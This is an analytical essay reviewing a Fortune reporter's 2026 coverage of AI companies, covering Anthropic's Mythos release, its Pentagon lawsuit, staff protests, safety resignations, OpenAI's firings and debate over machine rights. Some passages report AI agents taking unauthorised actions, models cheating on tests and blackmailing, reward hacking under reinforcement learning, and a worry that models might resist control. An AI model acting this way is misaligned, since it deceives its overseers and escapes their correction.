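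Nolan supported his complaint with examples. The Bank of England had pressed Anthropic to give British banks access to Mythos, and concern about it had dominated the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. But she included no one who opposed Bengio's plan or doubted that the United States and China could agree on one. She also wrote that the first companies to receive Mythos were all American technology firms, although her list of 7 April had included the bank JPMorganChase.

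Anthropic released a Mythos-class model to the public nine weeks after announcing Glasswing. Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026), published on 9 June, reported two versions: Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for the vetted partners. Fable 5 blocked requests in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and in most cases passed them to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Early data from Anthropic showed no rerouting in at least 95% of sessions. Fable 5 cost twice as much as the standard version of Opus 4.8.

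Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Nolan that the company was releasing the model because it felt "more confident" in its safeguards, but conceded that they might block some harmless requests at first. The 95% figure does not show how many of the rerouted requests were harmless or how many dangerous requests got through. Nolan reported that Anthropic had tested the filters extensively against attempts to evade them, but cited no outside test. She also reported that the company had confidentially filed for a share listing just over a week before, which gave readers a commercial reason for the timing as well as the official one.

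Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) focused more on the speed of the change, from a model for which no existing safeguards were sufficient to a public version in under three months. By then, about 200 organisations had access through Glasswing, according to Reuters' *Anthropic rolls out public version of Mythos without cybersecurity capability* (2026). Nolan had reported in April that Anthropic always intended to offer models of this class widely once it had new safeguards, so the release was not quite a reversal.

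### Military contracts and staff protests

While Nolan was reporting on Anthropic's leaks, the company was in court against the US government. *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a 'liar' with a 'God complex'* (2026), her article of 27 February, covered Anthropic's refusal of a final offer from the defence department. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out using Claude for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful use".

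The Trump administration then cancelled Anthropic's government contracts and designated the company a "supply-chain risk", which barred defence contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. On 9 March, Nolan reported in *Anthropic sues the Pentagon after being labeled a threat to national security* (2026) that Anthropic claimed the measures put hundreds of millions of dollars at risk in the near term. She quoted two lawyers who had argued in the publication Lawfare that the designation went beyond the law. They saw a contradiction in calling a supplier an acute threat while planning to use its product for another six months. She quoted no lawyer defending the designation, and the Pentagon declined to discuss the lawsuit.

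More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, supported Anthropic in a court filing. Nolan's *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (2026) noted that they had signed in a personal capacity. She suggested that the dispute "could also spark a wider revolt of tech workers". Her evidence was an earlier open letter with nearly 900 signatures and one resignation at OpenAI. The article also repeated Amodei's accusation, made in a memo, that OpenAI's leader had told "straight up lies". It did not mention that Amodei had since apologised for the memo, although Nolan had reported the apology the day before.

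*Anthropic data leak reveals powerful, secret Mythos AI model* (Oreskovic, 2026), an edition of the Fortune Tech newsletter, carried Nolan's short version of the leak story and reported that a federal judge had temporarily blocked the ban on Anthropic. *OpenAI, Google Workers Back Anthropic In DOD Usage Feud* (Briseño, 2026) reported that Google and OpenAI employees had backed the company in court again in June.

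The wider revolt had made limited progress by early May. Google had just signed its own agreement allowing the Pentagon to use its models for "any lawful purpose", and over 600 Google employees signed a letter against it. In 2018 a similar protest had helped end Google's work on Project Maven, a military programme for analysing drone footage. Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026) described the employees' leverage this time as "limited" in its headline. Current and former staff told Fortune that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened their bargaining power.

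The next day Fortune published Nolan's *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (2026). The Communication Workers Union said 98% of its members at DeepMind had backed a bid for recognition, which would cover around 1,000 staff in London. The workers wanted Google to stop supplying AI to the American and Israeli militaries. They also asked for an independent ethics body and the right to refuse work on moral grounds.

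The headline was misleading because only existing union members had voted. The article does not give their number, so the 98% could represent a large part of the staff or very few people. Google told Fortune that there had been "no vote to unionize". Nolan explained in the text that DeepMind's general staff had not voted. An editor's note shows that Fortune added Google's statement and details of the voting after publication, but it left "vote to unionize" in the headline. Two DeepMind employees spoke to Nolan anonymously. One hoped a union might win staff a place in ethics reviews or even on the board of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

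### Reporter, newsletter writer and host

Fortune now calls Nolan a senior AI reporter on its staff page and says she focuses on the major companies, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It has not published the date of the new title, but it still called her a "tech reporter" on a copy of her archive page that lists stories from 8 August 2026. She was already focusing on Anthropic that spring, when ten of the fifteen headlines in her archive from 26 March to 12 May named the company.

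Fortune also lists Nolan as a co-writer of its AI newsletter, Eye on AI, and as co-host of its video podcast, Fortune AI Weekly, with AI editor Jeremy Kahn. It gives no starting date for either role. In spring 2026 she was still introducing herself in Eye on AI as a stand-in, for Sharon Goldman on 16 April and for Kahn on 12 May. Fortune published at least six newsletters under her name between 10 April and 9 June.

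Her stage and broadcast work is harder to date. Fortune says she has moderated and spoken at events around the world and has appeared on NPR and BBC News, but it names no event or programme. Roush's hiring notice mentioned the NPR work, so that began before she joined the magazine. The 12 May newsletter includes an invitation to join "me and my fellow Fortune Tech co-chairs" at a conference in Aspen in June. Nolan signed that edition, but the invitation may have been Kahn's regular notice, so it is poor evidence that she was a co-chair.

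Nolan had more room for opinion in the newsletters than in her news stories. *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise* (Nolan, 2026), the 16 April edition, began with an attack on the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. A man had thrown a Molotov cocktail at the gate, and police arrested a 20-year-old suspect an hour later outside OpenAI's headquarters. AllMind's summary of the newsletter, which has the same title, lists the polls she cited. In an NBC poll in March, 26% of voters viewed AI positively and 46% negatively. Gallup found that excitement about AI among Generation Z had fallen from 36% to 22%, while anger had risen from 22% to 31%.

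The full headline added that this sentiment was "starting to turn violent", which is an interpretation. Gallup's figures show a change in mood among young people, but polls of how people feel about AI cannot establish that this mood led one person to throw a firebomb.

Nolan's judgement is easier to separate from her reporting in the 12 May edition, *Chatbots are becoming mental health tools before they are ready* (2026). Mpathic, a company founded by clinical psychologists, found that leading chatbots generally recognised direct threats of suicide but were less reliable with indirect signs, such as remarks about dieting or beliefs that grew more extreme during a conversation. In its tests of six models on misinformation, the most common harmful behaviour was reinforcing the user's existing beliefs. Nolan gave no failure rates and included no response from any AI company. Mpathic's chief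 executive, Grin Lord, wanted AI companies to involve clinicians in testing, which is in the interest of a company founded by clinicians.

Alongside the findings, Nolan cited a survey by the health policy organisation KFF, in which 16% of American adults said they had used chatbots for mental health information in the past year. She also recalled Allan Brooks, who spent more than 300 hours talking to ChatGPT, believing he had made a mathematical discovery. Brooks told Fortune that he had repeatedly asked the chatbot for a reality check and that it had kept reassuring him.

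In the closing paragraph, she gave her own view that the real danger may often be a chatbot that is "a bit too agreeable" or misses a small warning sign, rather than one that gives obviously dangerous advice. That follows closely from mpathic's results and the Brooks case. She had less support for her claim that the risks were "getting harder to block with safety filters", since none of the research she described compared filters over time.

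## Safety disputes inside the AI companies, September to December 2026

### A resignation at Anthropic

On 7 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced on social media that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He accused AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that far exceeds human ability and improves itself. Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (2026) appeared two days later.

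Coxon thought neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but raced anyway because they believed no competitor would be as careful. Nolan noted that public resignations of this kind are fairly common in the industry, but that Anthropic had largely avoided them.

Two of Coxon's former colleagues publicly agreed with parts of his post. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that the more senior employees were more worried. In the passages Nolan quoted, neither man repeated Coxon's charge that Anthropic was behaving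 irresponsibly.

Nolan compared Hubinger's figure with a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome from AI, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of advanced systems. She called the 10% "close to" Hubinger's number. But Hubinger's estimate covered the next ten years, and Nolan gave no time limit for the survey answers, so the two may differ much more than they appear to.

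Nolan printed no statement from either company about the resignation, but she summarised their executives' broader argument that safety and capability do not inherently conflict and that stronger models may help researchers make later ones safe. The day before Coxon's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called a race towards AI that builds its own improved versions risky and had favoured both voluntary slowdowns and binding rules.

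Nolan herself judged, with reasonable grounds, that both companies "seem to be struggling to find the right balance" between safety and commercial development. Both had paused some training to investigate unauthorised actions by their models, but OpenAI had started training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August, and both were preparing to sell shares to the public. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a letter asking for tools to slow automated AI development.

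On 12 September, according to the headline on Fortune's *Safety* page, Nolan reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slower race towards superintelligence and granted outside evaluators permanent access. Ortutay (2026) of the Associated Press recalled in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei wanted safety measures to have time to catch up. This brought him closer to Coxon, who had urged researchers to "call for different conditions", since an industry-wide slowdown would be one such change. They still disagreed about what Anthropic should do while its competitors carried on. On 16 September, Fortune reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, saw no need for an industry-wide slowdown, because competition would push companies to make their models safe.

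### What OpenAI disclosed

On 7 September, Nolan reported on an incident involving OpenAI's agents and a German wiki site, and on how long the company had kept it from the public. The headline gave the delay as "weeks". Four weeks later, she wrote in a newsletter, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (2026), that OpenAI had "reportedly" known for months and had disclosed nothing until independent researchers revealed the incident.

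A company might need several weeks to investigate before it could say anything reliable, but that excuse is much weaker after several months. In the newsletter, Nolan did not explain the change or name a source for the longer period. By her account, though, OpenAI already knew about the incident when the public learned of it from outsiders.

OpenAI conceded that it needed clearer disclosure standards. Ten days after Nolan's first story, it disclosed six more incidents. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) described these as the company's first reports under a new disclosure framework. Around the end of the month, OpenAI announced that it had alerted more than 100 outside organisations to "misaligned agent activity".

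That same week OpenAI fired three researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Nolan covered the dismissals on 5 October in Term Sheet, another Fortune newsletter, where she was standing in for a colleague and introduced herself as a senior AI reporter. OpenAI did not respond to her, but it had told The Wall Street Journal that the three broke its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information".

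Little else was public at that point. Bloomberg had reported that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, but nobody had named the organisation that received it. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wrote that this looked like firing whistleblowers. Nolan contrasted his view with that of Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group. Bullock explained that California protects employees who report to the government, to law enforcement or inside their own company, but not those who disclose information to private third parties or the press. He thought the law probably should not protect those disclosures, but withheld judgement on whether the firings were right.

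Nolan wrote that OpenAI should "absolutely" have disclosed some incidents sooner, but that it was unclear whether the three researchers' alleged disclosures had anything to do with those incidents. On the known facts, she thought, they probably did not qualify for legal protection. She still thought the firings were awkward for OpenAI, because the industry was slowly inviting outside safety groups in. Anthropic had promised access to evaluators such as METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. OpenAI had given METR and another group, Redwood Research, six days of access to investigate an earlier incident, and critics complained that METR got too little time and access. Korbak said he had been OpenAI's technical contact for that investigation.

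Fortune's summary line for the newsletter went too far in stating that AI labs "alone" decide for now what the public learns about their safety incidents. Nolan may not have written that line, and her own text contains a counterexample, since independent researchers had exposed the wiki incident. She also reported that California's attorney general had just issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI and that the Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic.

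Four days later, in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the researchers alleged that OpenAI had used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers. They also worried that it might retreat from a recent safety commitment. OpenAI denied all this. Forlini (2026) covered the researchers' letter, along with an internal memo and a public statement from the company, in Fortune's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. CBS News summed up OpenAI's case in its headline, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. The researchers said the dismissals would make other safety staff afraid to raise concerns.

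Nolan's caution on 5 October therefore holds up well, but the new allegations change the legal question she raised. Bullock was discussing disclosures to outsiders. If OpenAI punished the three for what they said inside the company, some of that speech might be protected under the distinction he drew.

### Why agents misbehave

On 16 October Nolan and a colleague, Wen Shao, published a story whose Fortune headline blamed "the labs' own training choices" for much of AI agents' misbehaviour. The accompanying picture showed a dog in clicker training, in which a click marks the right action and a treat follows.

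The comparison fits reinforcement learning, in which developers score a model's attempts at a task and adjust the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score usually measures the result. If a model gets the result in a way its developers would have forbidden, and the scoring does not catch it, training strengthens the forbidden behaviour along with the useful skill.

AI companies have known about this for a long time. In December 2016, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described how a badly specified reward can lead an agent to pursue the reward at the expense of what its designers wanted. An opinion column in Newsday compared reinforcement learning to dog training and called it the "original sin" of AI development. The column cited a July study in which every new model tested for cheating had attempted it. That result shows how common the behaviour is, but not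 what causes it. Anthropic later reduced the blackmail behaviour by changing the training, which is better evidence that training plays a causal role.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Scientific American that the companies have "multibillion-dollar incentives" to avoid such behaviour and still cannot, and its appearance at several developers suggests a stubborn problem that is not peculiar to one company. Training may still be to blame, because the developers may all share the same flawed methods. But his point casts doubt on whether the companies can simply make different "choices". A company that gave up reinforcement learning would lose one of its most effective ways of making models useful, and nobody has shown that a safer method would work as well.

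Another objection is to the phrase "going rogue", which Fortune's headline also used. A critic named Mitchell told Scientific American that if you ask an AI system to hack, "it hacks", and that calling this rogue behaviour can hide the human decisions behind it. Mitchell was more worried about people who deliberately give capable agents the tools and access to do harm. Nolan and Shao's headline also put responsibility on people, but for how they train the models, and both explanations could apply to the same incident.

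### Anthropic's safety culture

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. Nine days later, Fortune published Nolan's feature *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026). People worried about AI risk had founded the company and largely staffed it in its early years. Many early employees came from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good. Its followers came to rank AI among the most neglected dangers.

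Nolan's two main claims were that prominent people in AI safety had turned against Anthropic and that the company had struggled internally to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. The evidence is much stronger for one claim than for the other.

The evidence for the break with outsiders is strong and mostly public. Coxon had resigned publicly. On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters, including Coxon, gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on "recursive self-improvement", the use of AI systems to build more powerful ones without human help. The harshest criticism in the piece came from Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who later helped found Guidelight AI Standards, which draws up safety benchmarks for the industry. Speaking on the record, he said Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community" and that many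 researchers he knew thought it "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

Adler's charge is good evidence that some people were hostile to Anthropic, but it doesn't establish much about how the company behaved. He was passing on the views of people he knew, who may not have been typical of the field. The charge also compares companies, so someone could think Anthropic was the most likely to cause a catastrophe only because they expected it to build the most powerful system first, even if they believed it took more care than its competitors. Nolan introduced Adler as a former OpenAI employee, so his remark cannot be treated as an inside account of Anthropic.

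Nolan based the internal claim on "three former employees and two people familiar with the company", none of them named. Former employees often have good reasons to stay anonymous, including the confidentiality agreements that AI companies ask staff to sign. But anonymity makes their testimony harder for readers to weigh. Nolan's description omits what jobs the three had held, when they left and whether they had worked together. "Familiar with the company" could mean an investor, a contractor or a current employee who did not want to be described as one.

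Five unnamed people are very few in a company of more than 5,000, but the number is not the main weakness, because one person who was present when managers overruled a safety team would be better evidence than fifty who had heard about it. If the five accounts are independent and agree, they can establish that particular conflicts took place. Nolan's statement that the company had "at times, struggled to keep hold of" its culture stayed close to that. The accounts cannot establish that the culture of the whole company is weaker than it was in 2021. That would require a comparison over time, using evidence such as dated decisions in which a deadline took priority over a safety objection, internal staff surveys from different years, or departure rates from the safety teams. Nolan presented the most serious possibility, that Anthropic had already betrayed its founding principles, as a question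 that "some" were asking. This is fair to Anthropic, but it also means nobody is answerable for a grave suggestion in the article.

A named account can also be weak evidence. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) recalled that when he joined the company in a junior role in autumn 2022, a recruiter asked whether he would pledge two-thirds of his shares to charity and told him that all the founders had. Vendrov warned readers that he was working from memory, had picked out emotionally intense moments, and had "very little idea" what was happening across a large organisation with "many silos and secrets". The same limits could apply to Nolan's sources, but Vendrov's readers know what position he held and when, and can discount his story accordingly.

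Coxon's resignation, which Nolan had covered in September, does not fit the simple explanation that growth made Anthropic's staff care less about safety. Coxon said they understood the risks well and kept racing. Hubinger and Marks, who still worked there, had also voiced grave fears about AI in public, which is some evidence that the company tolerates dissent. The problem may be less what employees believe than what the company does despite those beliefs, and a feature about culture could miss that.

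Nolan also cited the warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in Anthropic's share prospectus as an example of how vocal the company had been. The warning is weaker evidence of conviction than it appears, because companies must disclose their risks to investors before they go public, as she had explained in September.

An Anthropic spokesperson answered that the company had tried to create "a race to the top on safety", in which AI companies compete to be careful, and remained true to its vision. This restates an intention without addressing whether growth had strained the culture. A slightly more concrete answer is that Amodei spends up to 40% of his time making sure the culture is good, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei is steering a possible $2 trillion IPO*. That shows he takes the problem seriously, although a chief executive might spend just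 as much time on a failing culture.

At least one critic thought effective altruists were gaining influence rather than losing it. In *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, Shultz (2026) complained that the listing had made billionaires and multimillionaires of employees who were effective altruists or sympathetic to the movement. Nolan's account can also be true, because Anthropic can lose outside allies while effective altruists inside the company grow rich. But Shultz's complaint suggests that effective altruism and the AI safety movement, which appear together in Nolan's headline, should be treated separately.

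### The delayed model

Two days after the feature, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next-generation model by at least six weeks. He wanted time to improve its alignment and protect its weights from theft. Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) reported that the delay could last beyond January if progress was too slow. Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted it.

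Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff indefinitely to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. These transfers address the doubts in Nolan's feature better than the spokesperson's statement did, because they take staff away from other work and an outside evaluator could in principle check them.

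Nolan repeatedly described the delay as a pause in the model's "release", although Amodei had postponed its training. The two are easy to confuse because Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A delay in training at least postpones the stronger model, while a company that only stops releasing models can still build stronger ones and use them internally, which is what worries critics of recursive self-improvement.

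Amodei also asked lawmakers for mandatory risk assessments of internal training runs, independent audits, and evaluators inside the companies with employee-like access. To limit recursive self-improvement, he proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one. Anthropic would try out a wait of 14 days, which Nolan noted was "far shorter". He rejected a complete halt to AI development as unrealistic and undesirable, but Ortutay, unlike Nolan, also quoted him as saying that if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop".

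Nolan reported the announcement alongside the company's other recent troubles, including the protest and a statement by a coalition under the Center for AI Safety that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Those critics had all spoken before the delay, and she did not quote any of them on whether six weeks was enough.

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened. The headline linked the rise to the news, which is plausible, since investors might welcome a company that looked careful. But Nolan also reported unconfirmed rumours over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption, though some experts had dismissed parts of them as overblown. Investors who believed the rumours could have bought shares for that reason instead.

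### What people might owe a machine

Fortune's magazine ran Nolan's essay *What rights do we owe a machine?* (2026) between the listing and the culture feature. It opens with Henry Shevlin, a Cambridge professor who became Google DeepMind's in-house philosopher in 2026. In February he received an email from an AI agent called Aris, which a Stanford student had set to do its own research when idle. The email mentioned his work on whether anyone could ever tell if an AI was conscious, and included the line "I genuinely don't know if there's something it's like to be me."

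Shevlin called such emails a "really interesting, weird new phenomenon". Nolan herself asked whether agents that were "truly curious" about their own existence might have some kind of consciousness. Describing them as "truly" curious assumes much of what is in dispute. A model trained on vast amounts of human writing, including philosophy, could produce such emails whether or not it felt anything.

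Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, considers the debate about AI consciousness itself dangerous. He fears that people convinced AI is conscious would support rights for AI systems, which would make the systems harder to control. In his essay *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026), he states categorically that AIs "do not feel, experience, or suffer". He also objects there to Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out the values the company wants the model to have, because it describes Claude's moral status as uncertain. His worry about control does not depend on his being right about consciousness, since a model trained to expect rights might resist control even if it felt nothing. But if a model did suffer, its suffering would be real even if giving it rights made it harder to control.

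Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame, attended a meeting where Anthropic engineers showed religious thinkers their research into how models work internally. The research impressed her but did not convince her that Claude was more than very sophisticated software, and she compared concern for its suffering with worrying about "treating Microsoft Excel properly". Pope Leo had stated in an encyclical that AI is not conscious and cannot become so. Anthropic has a "model welfare" team, conducts "exit interviews" with the models it retires, and lets models end abusive conversations. These are precautions under uncertainty and do not commit the company to the view that Claude is conscious.

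Nolan described one side's fear of giving rights to unfeeling systems and the other's fear of ignoring the suffering of millions of digital minds, but she did not take a side. In her own voice, she described the question of machine consciousness as unsettling and the question of moral status as one of the most pressing facing the companies' philosophers. Fortune's summary line adds that treating agents as conscious may change people's relationships with one another, but neither that line nor Nolan's comments amount to a claim that machines have rights.

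### The headlines of November

The Fortune archive lists fifteen stories by Nolan from 9 November to 3 December 2026. Twelve concern Anthropic or Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers depend on. Five of these are about Anthropic, six about Nvidia or its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and one about both companies. Nolan shared the byline on three of the twelve. Of fifteen consecutive stories from March 2025, eight were about Musk's companies, USAID or DOGE.

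Much of the Anthropic coverage followed the company's share price. On 10 November, during a sell-off in AI stocks, Anthropic set a price range that valued it at up to $1.4 trillion. On 19 November the shares jumped 30% in early trading, valuing the company at $2 trillion, and the next day they fell to five cents above the offer price. The sale raised $81 billion, the most of any public offering on record, according to Ortutay. The Nvidia stories covered Huang's exit as chief executive, its effect on the AI boom and on Anthropic's listing, and the board's unanimous decision to reinstate him, which Nolan reported on 23 November.

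The other three headlines are the machine-rights essay and two pieces from 3 December on internet security. Only the culture feature and the story about the delayed model are clearly about AI safety disputes. The count is weak evidence that her interests had moved from safety to finance, because most AI reporters would have spent November covering a record share sale and the temporary loss of Nvidia's chief executive.
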